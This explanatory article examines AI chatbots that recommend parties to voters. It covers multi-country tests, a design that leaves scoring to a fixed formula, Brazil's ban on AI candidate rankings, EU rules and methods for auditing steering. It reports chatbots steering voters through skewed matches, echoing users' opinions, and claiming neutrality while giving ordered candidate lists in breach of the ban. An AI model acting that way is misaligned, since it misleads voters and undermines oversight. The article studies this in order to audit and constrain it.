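The test also differed from a conversation in that Gemini received the voters in files of 20 and had to return each file as a completed table with one party name per row. Its answer for one person may have affected its answer for the next. The paper lists each person's actual vote among the columns in the data prepared for Gemini, but says elsewhere that the model received only preferences and priorities. If the files did include the vote, it could have biased some answers towards the party the person had chosen.

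### A model's opinions are a poor guide to its advice

The Danish researchers ran two experiments in February and March 2026. In the first, they had the models answer questions from Altinget's candidate test. The answers placed all the models in the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative. Stephanie Brandl, who led the study, said research in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands had produced similar results.

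In the second experiment, the models recommended parties to invented voters whose answers came from real candidates. The models disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as the first choice.

The models' own answers leaned left, but the parties that gained from their advice came from the left, the centre and the right. The three parties that the researchers singled out as over-recommended did not include either of the two they used to describe the models' own position. A political quiz measures a chatbot's own positions, so finding out whether it steers voters requires testing its recommendations.

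These models had no background material and relied on what they had learned in training, so the Danish test is further evidence that recommendations can be skewed without web search. However, an even spread is the right yardstick only if each party contributed the same number of candidate profiles. A party with twice as many profiles as another should get twice as many recommendations.

Results from the other countries don't show a shared lean either. In Germany, Gemini favoured the far right over the centre-right, and the centre-left over the Left party. The Dutch chatbots favoured one party on the left and one on the right. In Japan, three of the five models named the LDP to nearly half the voters who gave no opinion, which is the opposite of a left-wing default. Centre parties were disadvantaged in the Netherlands, but the centrist Moderates gained in Denmark.

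### Which causes the tests can separate

The effect of chance is the easiest to assess. Atkinson and Saproza ran all 6,022 voters through Gemini a second time and got the same party for 85% of them. About one voter in seven would get a different answer just by asking again. That is a serious fault in a tool meant to report a match, but the parties' totals were almost identical in both runs, so it doesn't favour any party.

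Gemini disagreed with the formula for 32% of voters, and for many of them its usual answer was a different party from the formula's. Random variation alone can't explain the disagreement, because two runs of Gemini agreed with each other for 85% of voters. If the formula's party had always been Gemini's most likely answer, the runs would have agreed for at most 68%, since two runs can't agree more often than the most likely answer comes up.

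Tie-breaking matters in Japan, where the prompts made ties unavoidable and the models kept breaking them in the same direction. But ties don't explain why the models preferred the Communists to the Social Democrats. They also can't explain the results for the Dutch profiles that exactly matched a party, or for the Japanese voters who wanted more defence spending.

Errors about party positions are a likely cause of those failures. Even the best models in Dalerci and colleagues' test got about a third of German parties' answers wrong. A model that can't distinguish the CDA from similar parties can match voters to it only by luck. However, none of the four tests measured a model's accuracy about the parties before measuring its recommendations, so the results don't show whether the failures come from such errors or from a preference for certain names.

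Party prominence fits some of the results. The AfD gets a lot of attention and Gemini named it too often, while Team Mirai is a small party and the models overlooked it in favour of the LDP. Prominence also fits the German results better than Atkinson and Saproza's other suggestion, that Gemini may favour parties that take a strong position on the voter's side. That should have helped the Left as well as the AfD, but the Left lost ground.

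Prominence explains other results poorly. Centrist Reform is a larger party than the Communists, and some models never put Venstre first, although it is one of Denmark's oldest parties. But prominence in a model's training data may differ from prominence in an election, since a party that is small in parliament could have a large online archive and be very common in the training text. A name swap could help test this, but none of these four tests included one.

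A matching tool is supposed to change its answer when the voter's views change, which makes it harder to tell how far models tell users what they want to hear. But the answer shouldn't depend on who the voter seems to be, and in the Japanese test it did to a small extent. The models recommended the LDP to women less often than to men with the same opinion and region, by 0.5 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 points in GPT-4o Mini.

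Stating a party loyalty might affect voting advice much more, as it did GPT-4o's own opinions in Batzner and colleagues' test. Atkinson and Saproza point out that real users' accounts will often have a history, so earlier conversations could influence the answer. Someone who has complained to a chatbot about the government for months may be matched with a different party than a neighbour who has the same views but a new account.

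## Building an assistant that explains while a fixed method scores

In the Dutch and Japanese tests, language models often did badly at picking the party nearest to a voter, so an assistant can leave that job to a distance formula. The model handles the conversation, while a short published program uses the formula to compare the voter's answers with party positions that people recorded before the election. The model can send the answers to the program and receive the scores, but it can't change the formula or the positions.

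### A dated bank of statements and positions

The program works from one public file, the bank, which holds the statements and the documented party positions. Every change to the bank gets a new version number, so if a voter's result differs between two visits, she can find out whether a party changed its position or she changed her answers.

The choice of statements in the bank can still steer voters. If there are none on fishing quotas, a coastal voter's main issue won't affect the score. The model can quote what the parties have written about quotas, but it should make clear that the score leaves them out. Letting the model add statements during the conversation would bring back the problem of follow-up questions that happen to suit one party.

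A bank takes a lot of work. An alternative is to have the model search the parties' programmes, as the German chatbot wahl.chat did for the 2025 federal election. According to *Wahl.chat*, a page from the Technical University of Munich, a team of five students built it, and GPT-4o writes the answers from relevant excerpts. *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools* (2025) quotes the website's promise of "neutral answers based on the parties' election programs".

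TU Dortmund University (2025) compared the chatbot's answers with the parties' positions in the Wahl-O-Mat and found that they differed in a quarter of cases. For a similar tool, wahlweise.info, they differed in half. The answers also depended heavily on what the user typed. At the lower rate, 9 or 10 of a party's 38 positions would differ from the Wahl-O-Mat, so searching good documents can't replace a bank of positions that people have checked.

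### Explaining both sides

Before the voter answers a statement, the model can explain the terms, the current law and each side's arguments. Kamoen and Liebrecht tested a chatbot that mainly explained terms and current law. Its users answered an average of 1.63 out of six factual questions correctly, compared with 1.20 for people who filled in a plain questionnaire. But the plain questionnaire had no explanations, so the improvement may have come more from the information than from the chat format.

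Later experiments support that suspicion. In *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026) added a chatbot to a copy of StemWijzer. They tested it before the 2023 Dutch election on 93 students and on 144 people approached in places such as hairdressers and tattoo shops. In both groups, people with the chatbot felt they knew more than people without it, but did no better on factual questions. A third experiment compared the chatbot with ordinary web buttons that led to the same information. People rated the two about equally but looked up more with the buttons.

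The students clicked one of the chatbot's suggested questions on 44.9% of statements but typed their own on only 3.3%. The chatbot answered only 48.1% of the typed questions correctly. It used AI to recognise what a question was about, then gave an answer that a person had written. A current language model would understand many more questions, but nobody would have checked its answers in advance.

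Explanations can steer voters by giving one side better arguments. Kamoen and colleagues always showed equal numbers of arguments for and against, up to three per side, and chose the ones parties used most often. For *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications*, Van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026) showed this format to local politicians in 20 interviews. One noticed that the three arguments on one side filled four lines, while the three on the other filled only three. Another objected that picking the most common arguments would always leave out those of more extreme parties. Arguments can also be equal in number but unequal in quality. In work on a German chatbot, described below, researchers had trouble getting language models to produce consistently conservative arguments.

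The safest approach is to have a model draft the explanations from the parties' own reasons, and have people with different politics edit and approve them before the tool opens. The live model then shows the approved text first and writes only the answers to follow-up questions, quoting the statement bank's sources. This takes a lot of work, since a bank of 40 statements with three explanations each needs 120 approved texts, and answers to unusual questions still go unchecked.

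The politicians' views support the same conclusion, though politicians have an obvious interest in controlling what voters read about their parties. In 16 of the 20 interviews, they opposed giving a language model full control. Most of those who discussed a model limited to selected sources liked the idea.

They agreed less on when to show party names. In 14 interviews they preferred to have each party's position beside the statement, but one politician worried that users would then answer to suit the party they already favoured. The assistant can first give the arguments without names, then show which parties hold them once the voter has answered. But the voter then answers without a cue that many people use to make sense of an issue.

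Even a balanced explanation can change the match, because it changes the answers. Among the students, 13.6% of answers were neutral or skipped with the chatbot and 18.8% without it, a difference of about one and a half statements out of 30. The second group showed a similar but less certain difference. Fewer guesses should improve the match, but the extra answers may have favoured one side. The researchers couldn't tell, because privacy rules kept them from seeing whether people had agreed or disagreed.

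### Turning her words into an answer

Atkinson and Saproza point out that real users are unlikely to put their preferences into numbers the way survey respondents do. A voter may write, "I'd like more of a say, but not on taxes." The model can suggest that this means "agree" on binding referendums, but it may be wrong, and a small misreading can change which party matches best.

The safeguard is to show her the exact statement, her own words, and all five possible answers with none selected, and to count nothing until she chooses. The model also shouldn't fill in answers she hasn't given, such as by assuming that someone who wants lower taxes opposes a rent cap. This adds a click per statement, and some users will give up. Anyone who finds it tedious should be able to skip the chat and answer with buttons.

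Facts the model remembers from earlier chats can affect this step too. If the voter once mentioned that she is a nurse, the model may read a vague answer as more left-wing than she meant. The voting conversation should therefore start without access to earlier chats, though she may then have to repeat herself. Only the answers she has confirmed should go to the program. She can still ask for simpler language, as long as the model doesn't also choose arguments to please her.

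### Calculating and reporting

The program receives the voter's confirmed answers and any weights she has set, and returns each party's distance under every measure on the published list. It identifies parties by code numbers, so a party's name can't affect its score. The scores go straight from the program to the screen, so the model can't miscopy them. The drawback is that the program ignores anything she can't express as an answer or a weight, such as her distrust of a party's leader.

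The model's wording around the score can still favour a party. "Party B, surprisingly" and "Party B, a controversial choice" both imply a judgement, and so does a warning about only one party's budget. Using fixed sentences to report results would prevent most of this, though it would make the assistant sound stiff. The model can then answer questions about the result, using the same sources for every party.

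Operators can also filter requests for the model's own opinion. Van Veggel and colleagues describe a prototype, built by the researcher Dieing, that gave a prepared reply when users asked for its political views or a voting recommendation, though its filters still needed work.

Finally, the assistant should keep a log of the bank version, the explanations it showed, what the voter wrote, the answers she confirmed, the scores and the final reply. She should get a copy so she can trace a strange result to its cause. Because the log is also a detailed record of her politics, the operator should keep only anonymous totals unless she agrees to share more. This protects her but leaves outside researchers with less to examine, as the Dutch team found.

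### A voter between two parties

The voter in the scoring example agreed with four statements. Her nearest party was B by city-block distance but A by Euclidean distance. Suppose the statements are, in order, about binding referendums, a rent cap, free buses and new nuclear power stations.

She starts by writing that people should have a say on big laws. The assistant replies, "That sounds like support for binding referendums. Which of these five answers fits best?" She chooses "agree", does the same for the other three statements and asks which party she should vote for. A good reply would be:

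> Either Party A or Party B could be your closest match, depending on how much your disagreement with B over nuclear power counts. You and B gave the same answers on referendums, rents and buses, but B strongly opposes new nuclear power stations and you support them. A is neutral on all four issues. B is closer to you if every step of disagreement counts equally, and A is closer if large disagreements count extra. C doesn't come first either way. Does nuclear power matter more to you than the other three issues, less, or about the same?

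Her answer to this question could move her towards either party. The table gives the distances for three possible weights on nuclear power, with the lowest in each row in bold. The Euclidean distances use Smartvote's weighting method.

| Weight on nuclear power | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | City-block | 3.5 | **1.5** | 4 |
| Half | Euclidean | 1.80 | **1.50** | 2 |
| Same as the others | City-block | 4 | **3** | 5 |
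| Same as the others | Euclidean | **2** | 3 | 2.65 |
| Double | City-block | **5** | 6 | 7 |
| Double | Euclidean | **2.65** | 6 | 4.36 |

B comes first under both measures if nuclear power matters half as much to her as the other issues, and A comes first under both if it matters twice as much. If she says "about the same", the assistant should leave the two parties level and offer to show their reasons.

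A worse reply would be "Party B is your best match at 81%, although its energy policy may worry you." The percentage is correct for city-block distance, but the reply leaves out Party A and nudges her away from Party B.

The confirmation step matters here as well, because recording one answer a single point off can change the result. If the model had recorded "strongly agree" on referendums, C, which was otherwise out of contention, would have tied with B under city-block distance and won outright under Euclidean distance.

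### When the model does everything

Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite design in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament election, 331 people in Germany used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. They could ask it anything, then choose some parties and topics and respond to 10 statements. GPT-4o wrote the statements. It described the parties' positions from what it had learned in training, with no documents to consult, and ranked the parties at the end without a formula.

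Users gave the assistant a median usability score of 84 out of 100 and praised its simple language and the chance to ask follow-up questions. One described the Wahl-O-Mat's results as "a wall of text", and another said he only ever looked at its percentages. People without a degree had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge as people with a master's degree. But the researchers didn't test what anyone had learned, and people can feel better informed without knowing more, as the Dutch students showed.

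Only 39% of participants responded to all 10 statements. Participants received a fixed payment, so they had little reason to continue. Nine of the ten interviewees wanted to see sources. Some participants said the chatbot repeated their own opinions back to them. One interviewee trusted its recommendations until the interviewer mentioned possible errors, and only then noticed that it had never disagreed.

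About 11.5% of users thought the chatbot favoured some parties. The odds of this rose by 32% with each step to the right on a scale from 0 to 10, so someone at 8 had about four times the odds of someone at 3. The sample leaned left, so a more representative one might have complained more often. The Greens were the favourite party of 23.6% of participants but won 11.9% of the vote, while the CDU/CSU was the favourite of 6.9% and won 30.0%. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with those from a formula, so their study can't show whether the complaints were justified.

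A bank and a calculator would have supplied the missing sources and a ranking that users could check, but they wouldn't have stopped the chatbot from echoing people's opinions. To avoid that, it also needs to give the arguments against a voter's view, even when she doesn't ask for them.

### Tools in the 2026 elections

Kamoen and colleagues, publishing in February 2026, knew of no real election in which voters had used a voting advice application with a built-in chatbot. Less careful tools were already available. According to Tweede Kamer (2026), a record of questions in the Dutch parliament, the MP Bikker asked in February about AI-generated voting aids in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen. She mentioned numerous errors and even nonexistent parties. The interior minister, Heerma, shared her concern. A fixed bank would at least rule out invented parties, because the program can only score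 the parties in it.

In the United States, the nonprofit VoteMate offers a free ballot assistant that draws mainly on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan source of election information, according to a press release (VoteMate, 2026). An earlier profile on MovingWorlds described a plan to give each option on the ballot an "alignment score" for the voter's stated beliefs. Such a score would be trustworthy only if it used good data and voters could see the formula and the position behind it.

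There is some evidence that the data help. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes the California and Texas experiment, whose AI guide also used Ballotpedia. People who used the guide were better at choosing candidates who fitted their policy preferences than people who used their preferred source of election information. The same team plans to test VoteMate and compare it with leading language models on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions each will answer.

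BallotBot, the Arizona Secretary of State's official assistant, has a much narrower scope. The version updated for the 2026 elections answers questions about matters such as registration and early voting, so it has far less opportunity to favour a candidate, but it can't help anyone choose one.

### An assistant without a matching tool

Most voters who turn to AI will use a general assistant with no bank or calculator. It can still explain well if it has a good source. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) tested a different chatbot, also called BallotBot, which had access to California's official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures. Its users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than people who used the ordinary digital guide. The chatbot had no clear effect on which way they voted.

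A general assistant can also quote the parties and compare them on the issues a voter names. If she names three, it can put each party's position in a table with links, mark any gaps and let her count the agreements. The table covers only three issues, but she can check all of it.

The assistant shouldn't give a percentage match or name the party closest to the voter overall. It also shouldn't say it has compared all the parties if its search covered only some. Many assistants can run code and could write a distance formula during the conversation, but they would then be choosing the formula and recording the parties' positions after hearing the voter's views, and the next voter might get a different method.

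If she wants a match, the assistant can send her to a voting advice application for her election, explain the statements she finds confusing and go through the result with her. Many local elections have no such tool. In those elections, the assistant should stop at comparing the candidates on the issues she cares about and tell her which candidates it found nothing about.

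## What laws, professional standards and developers' rules require

In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) barred AI providers from ranking candidates, even when a voter asks them to. An assistant that runs a voter's answers through an open formula and shows her the scores would probably break this rule. European law regulates systems meant to influence votes but doesn't ban them, and developers of voting advice applications have their own standard, which accepts open rankings.

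### Brazil's ban

The ban is in Article 28 of the court's rules on election propaganda, in a paragraph added by the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). It applies to companies that offer "artificial intelligence systems or equivalent technology". These companies may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances. They also may not give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote or favour anyone "directly or indirectly". Both prohibitions apply even when the user asks for such a response.

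Some answers clearly break these rules and some clearly don't, but several useful ones are in between.

| Answer | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| "Vote for Party A" | Breaks it |
| "You agree with A on 13 statements and B on 12" | Probably breaks it, since this is a ranking |
| Candidates in order of their poll results | Disputed |
| Each candidate's position on rents, in random order | Probably allowed |
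| Advice on how to compare candidates, with no names | Allowed |

The ban on ranking has no exception for accurate or requested rankings. A company that provides a requested match could reasonably argue that it isn't favouring anyone, because the voter's own answers set the order, but the text treats favouring as a separate offence from ranking. A questionnaire that uses only a fixed formula might fall outside the ban because it isn't AI, although the words "equivalent technology" leave that in doubt. That argument would be weaker for an assistant that passed the same answers to the same formula.

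It is harder to judge whether lists ordered by polls break the ban. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute that tests whether chatbots comply with the ban, found no settled case law. It also considered the four verbs (rank, recommend, suggest, prioritise) unclear, as it explains in *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026). It therefore chose to count every ranking as a violation, whatever the criterion.

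That is too strict for a voter who asks who is leading in the polls, because she is asking for a ranking. It makes more sense when she asks who the *best* candidate is and gets a list of the most popular ones. The choice of measure can also change the order. In May, the chatbot Perplexity cited the betting site Polymarket, which gave Senator Flávio Bolsonaro a 43.65% chance of winning the presidency and President Lula 37.5%. The same answer listed Bolsonaro first, although it also cited a Quaest poll with Lula five points ahead.

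### How the chatbots behaved

AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) describes the first tests after the ban. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all still ranked candidates when the news agency asked them in April who the best ones were. ChatGPT gave its "honest conclusion" that the "technically" best options were Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema, although Freitas had ruled out running. Lula came between second and fifth, and Flávio Bolsonaro came last or didn't appear.

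ITS Rio's tests are more systematic. The researchers opened a new free account with each of seven chatbots and asked every question in a fresh conversation. They asked who was running for president, whom to vote for, and who was best overall or on crime, health and the economy. They also asked for the best candidate for governor in five states. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the results for March and May. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) gives those for July, when the researchers covered all 26 states and the federal district.

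| Chatbot | Answers that ranked, March (before the ban) | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

Six of the seven chatbots ranked candidates before the ban, and all seven did so after it. The ban didn't stop the practice, but the table is weaker evidence that ranking increased. The May percentages are consistent with about 11 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's rate by nine points and could account for ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91%. Meta AI's increase is too large to be explained by one answer. Meta had replaced the underlying model in April, which ITS Rio thinks may explain the change.

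The share of questions about governors also rose, from less than half in May to about four fifths in July. *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026) reports that the chatbots ranked candidates in 93% of July's answers about governors and 81% of those about the presidency. With May's mix of questions, July's average would have been about 86%, which is still higher than in May, but by less than the difference shown in the table.

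ITS Rio defines ranking broadly, to include calling one candidate the favourite, giving one more prominence, and naming only a few without explaining the choice. Naming only a few matters for small parties. In May, few of the chatbots mentioned Samara Martins, Hertz Dias or Rui Costa Pimenta, three presidential hopefuls with little support in the polls.

But the definition also covers answers that many people would call neutral. When asked in July for the best presidential candidate, Claude declined to say whom to vote for and offered a "neutral overview" of the main candidates, beginning with Lula. ITS Rio counted this as a ranking because Claude had put the candidates in order. Any list of two or more names has an order, so a strict enough reading would prevent a chatbot from saying who is running.

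Counting rankings can miss steering by wording. In March, Claude described several politicians' positions on crime and then warned about campaign speeches that promised "more police without control" and more guns. Readers can tell which candidates that warning hurts without seeing a ranking. ITS Rio's reports quote the answer but don't measure this kind of favouritism separately.

A few answers did comply. When the researchers asked for the best candidate for governor of Pernambuco, DeepSeek named nobody and suggested comparing proposals, records in office and alliances. ChatGPT gave similar advice when they asked whom to vote for as president. It was the first time since March that it hadn't ranked candidates in response to that question.

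Lopes (2026) reports in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that a study by the campaign group Ekō also found misinformation and personalised answers, and that some chatbots even suggested candidates. The newspaper Correio Braziliense ran its own test and found differences between the chatbots.

### Compliance plans and the October vote

The TSE's ban sets no penalty. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine. But the amount isn't fixed in advance, and a company could challenge it. If the fine is upheld only after the election, it comes too late to help the voters who got the answers.

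In July the court issued an ordinance that requires a compliance plan from AI services and other platforms with more than five million monthly users in Brazil (TSE, 2026). Smaller services must still obey the ban, and the court can ask them for a simpler plan. For each measure, a company has to give a deadline and an expected result. It must also publish an overall indicator of how well the measure is working, not just describe its procedures. The court can order a technical audit, and a company can't prove compliance by its own declaration alone.

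This is a sensible design. The obvious indicator for the ban on ranking is a rate like ITS Rio's, provided the court and the companies agree on what counts as a ranking. Companies may withhold some information as a trade secret, but if the court's president rejects the reason, the court records a partial failure to comply and publicly names the missing item.

The ordinance came late, however. Companies had until 16 August to file their plans (InfoMoney, *Big techs apresentam medidas para combater fake news*, 2026). *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms did so and that their plans included ways to avoid recommending a vote. The court was still reviewing the plans on 9 September, and Terra's *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that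 had filed. The ordinance gives a company at least ten working days to respond to a request for changes, so a company that received one on 9 September would have had until at least 23 September, eleven days before the first round of voting.

Prosecutors also worked with ITS Rio on the July tests, and in September they asked the court about its meetings with AI companies, as Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026) reports. Nascimento complains in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* (2026) that Brazil had a ban but no public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. ITS Rio has since partly filled that gap by collecting chatbots' answers about the presidential race and every governor's race each day, and researchers can ask for access.

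Chatbots looked better by one measure two days before the vote. A study by FGV, a Brazilian university and research centre, found that they avoided recommending candidates, but that they named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both (Caparroz, 2026, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*).

Caparroz cautions that listing Lula before Bolsonaro isn't a sign of political preference. Lula may have come first because he was the sitting president or because he led a Genial/Quaest poll in August by 39% to 30%. Alphabetical order doesn't explain it, since Bolsonaro would come first by either first name or surname. The order was almost the same for everyone, and it would be easy to randomise. FGV's result also shows that compliance depends on how the ban is interpreted. The same answers comply if it covers only recommendations, but many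 break it if every unexplained order counts as a ranking.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or the way people vote. Tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising a campaign's logistics, are exempt. Providers of high-risk systems may sell them, but must manage their risks, document how they work, keep logs, provide for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy.

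Whether a general assistant is high-risk on this ground depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sells a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions doesn't intend it to influence votes, so the chatbot probably isn't high-risk on this ground, even if thousands of people ask it how to vote.

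A team that builds an election guide on the same model is more likely to face the Act's high-risk duties, because the Act can treat anyone who gives a general system a high-risk purpose as its provider. The team could argue that it intends to inform voters, not influence them. That might work legally, but the British panel experiment showed that an honest match can change votes, so the two are hard to separate. Somewhat perversely, a careful tool with a published formula could face heavier duties than a general chatbot that improvises its method.

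Under the Act as the EU passed it in 2024, these duties start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act's separate rules for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but they don't specify how a chatbot should answer a question about voting.

The Digital Services Act applies to services based on their type and size, regardless of the provider's intent. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, and pay for independent audits every year. These duties apply to Google Search and X, including their built-in AI features. They apply to a standalone chatbot only if it counts as a search engine or a platform, and neither category is a good fit for a service that writes its own answers.

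Erikson points to these audits as a model for other countries. She also worries that a chatbot could work sponsored political content into its advice, since OpenAI has been testing adverts in ChatGPT. EU law already requires political adverts to disclose how they target people. The large platforms responded by no longer accepting political adverts in the EU, and she thinks countries that copy the rule should first work out with the platforms how to apply it.

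### The profession's own standard

Researchers and builders of voting advice applications drew up the Lausanne Declaration in 2013. It isn't law, and no regulator enforces it. It calls for tools that are open, transparent, impartial and methodologically sound. In practice, a tool should be freely accessible to voters, and its makers should explain why they included or left out parties, disclose who funds the tool, and document the parties' positions and the matching formula.

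The declaration allows rankings, which most of these tools produce, but calls for outsiders to be able to examine how the tool arrived at them. A result such as "You agree with A on 13 statements and B on 12" meets that standard if the statements, positions and formula are public. Claude's overview of the Brazilian candidates does worse because it gives no reason for its order or its choice of names.

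The standard was written for fixed questionnaires, which leaves a gap for assistants. An operator could publish a perfect formula while a language model explained the statements differently to each user. The documentation would also have to include the approved explanations and the instructions to the model.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI told AFP that ChatGPT is "trained not to favor candidates". Under the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, a model was to present the significant views on a disputed question fairly and not steer users towards an agenda of its own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information and neutral terms. Claude should also, by default, keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, as most professionals do when dealing with the public.

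Google told AFP that Gemini generates responses based on users' prompts, and that these don't necessarily reflect the company's views. Even if that is true, it is no defence in Brazil, where the ban applies to answers that users request. It also doesn't address steering, which can happen even if the company holds no view. When researchers asked Gemini whom to vote for in ITS Rio's March test, it replied that it could not and should not tell them, then gave a list of names.

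These principles are more useful when a voter asks what the model thinks than when she asks which party is closest to her own views, because the model can answer the second question without giving an opinion. A model could follow the principles and still name the wrong party because it got a manifesto wrong or broke a tie without telling her. Fairness on disputed questions also doesn't determine which of a dozen candidates to mention first.

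A useful rule would therefore give separate instructions for when a user asks which party the model would choose, asks it to compare parties, or asks which party matches their views. Developers could test each instruction much more easily than a general promise to be neutral.

### Refuse, or answer under rules

People who want assistants to refuse to match voters with parties can point out that assistants often get the match wrong and that the mistake is hard to notice. A voter whose views fit the Dutch CDA but who is matched with the PVV gets a fluent answer with no sign of the error. Theo Araujo, who directs the Amsterdam School of Communication Research, told AFP that voters are likely to assume chatbots are neutral or objective and so process their answers "less critically". A biased newspaper has rivals that will point out its mistakes, but nobody else sees a voter's private conversation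 with an assistant. If a model makes the same mistake for thousands of people, a party can lose votes without anyone noticing.

Erikson argues that chatbots should answer voters' questions, but under rules. She calls Brazil's response far-reaching and thinks it neglects the people chatbots could help most, who lack the background knowledge that manifestos assume. Atkinson and Saproza's German results give this some support, since Gemini's advice helped the least interested voters more than the most interested.

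But those voters are also the least likely to spot a bad match, and Gemini matched some of the Germans with a party that suited them less well than the one they had voted for. Supporters of refusal can add that a voter loses very little if the assistant sends her to a good voting advice application instead.

Many local elections have no such tool, though, and refusal also has drawbacks. Meta AI was the only chatbot in ITS Rio's March test that never ranked anyone, but it also gave no sources. When the researchers asked who was running for president, it couldn't find any specific information about the candidates, so it wouldn't have helped a voter who knew nothing about the race.

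Refusing also often fails. Users can press a chatbot until it names someone, and GPT-5 Mini refused some political groups in Japan more often than others. In Brazil, chatbots usually refused politely, then gave a list in an unexplained order. That is arguably worse than openly matching the voter to a party, because the voter has just read that the assistant is staying neutral.

The evidence supports having a general assistant refuse to match voters to parties if it would have to rely on memory or a web search. It doesn't support refusal by a tool that scores voters' answers against parties' documented positions using a published formula. Brazil's ban covers both kinds of matching if an assistant presents the result.

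The TSE could fix this with a narrow exception for matches that a voter requests, if they use only her answers, include every candidate and follow a public method. Operators would have to prove that they met those conditions, and the court's ordinance already has the right rule for this because it doesn't accept a company's word as proof.

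## Auditing an assistant for steering

To find out whether an assistant steers voters, an auditor has to test it on many voters whose views are known, then compare its answers with the parties that fit those views. A company can't rule out steering by publishing a few good answers, because steering doesn't show in the wording.

### Fixing the claim in advance

A claim that an assistant is neutral can be tested only if it specifies the product, the election, the language, the dates and how much the voter reveals. For example, a company might claim that from 1 to 14 September, when voters use the free version of its app in Dutch and respond to 30 statements, the app will recommend each party at a rate within 3 percentage points of the rate produced by a published formula.

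The auditor should publish the claim, the formulas and the pass marks before sending the first prompt. With 15 parties and several measures, some results will look good or bad by chance, so anyone who picks the measures afterwards can choose ones that support the conclusion they want.

The burden of proof should be on the company to show that any difference between parties is small. In an ordinary significance test, the assistant would pass if the auditor found no clear difference, which makes the smallest audit the easiest to pass. To meet this burden with a limit of 3 points either way, the whole 95% confidence interval has to fit inside the limit. A measured difference of 0.5 points with a margin of error of 2.4 would pass, because the interval runs from −1.9 to 2.9. An audit a quarter of that size would have a margin of 4.8, and the same 0.5 points would fail.

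### Three sets of voters

**Party-derived profiles** have an obvious right answer, the party whose answers they copy. Using every statement gives only one profile per party, but the auditor can make as many variants as she needs by repeatedly drawing 20 of the 38 statements at random. If two parties gave identical answers to the 20 statements, either one is correct.

**Survey profiles** are the answers of real people, who combine opinions in ways no party does. They should come from a random sample of voters, not just from people who use voting tools. The survey has to use the same statements the parties answered.

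**Tied profiles**, in which a voter's views match two parties equally well, show which party the assistant favours when those views don't favour either. They are easiest to build from yes-or-no statements, because every disagreement is then the same size and, with equal weights, a tie under city-block distance is also a tie under Euclidean distance. Suppose parties A and B disagree on ten statements. One voter sides with A on the first five and with B on the rest, and a second voter does the reverse. An assistant that gives more weight to the first five statements will favour A for the first voter and B for the second. If it names A for both, the weight it gives to each statement can't explain the result.

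A few hundred prompts that express no opinions make a useful control, as in Miyazaki and Hall's Japanese test. The assistant should respond to these by asking what the voter thinks.

### What to change between runs

Earlier tests found skewed recommendations but didn't show whether the models misjudged the parties' positions or favored certain names. An auditor can separate these causes by giving the assistant the same voters in several versions.

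| Version | Compare it with | A difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Real party names, positions supplied | Real names, no positions supplied | Errors about what the parties want |
| Swapped or invented names, positions supplied | Real names, positions supplied | Favouring a name |
| Parties in random order | Parties in a fixed order | Favouring a place in the list |
| Retrieval on | Retrieval off | An effect of the sources it finds |
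| A second language | The first language | An effect of the language |
| Views given over five messages | Views given in one message | An effect of the conversation |

For the name swap, the auditor must supply the parties' positions and turn off retrieval, or the model may look up what each party really wants. Even then, the model may recognise a well-known party from its programme. Swapping two parties with similar positions is more believable than giving the far right's programme to the Greens, and using an invented name such as "Party K" provides a second check.

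Turning retrieval on doesn't guarantee that the model searches. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the American midterms. Links in a reply don't reliably show whether the model searched, so the auditor needs the search log where the company provides one. All the models in Miyazaki and Hall's main test had web search, but Gemini 2.5 Flash put links in only 0.1% of its replies, while both versions of Grok put them in every one.

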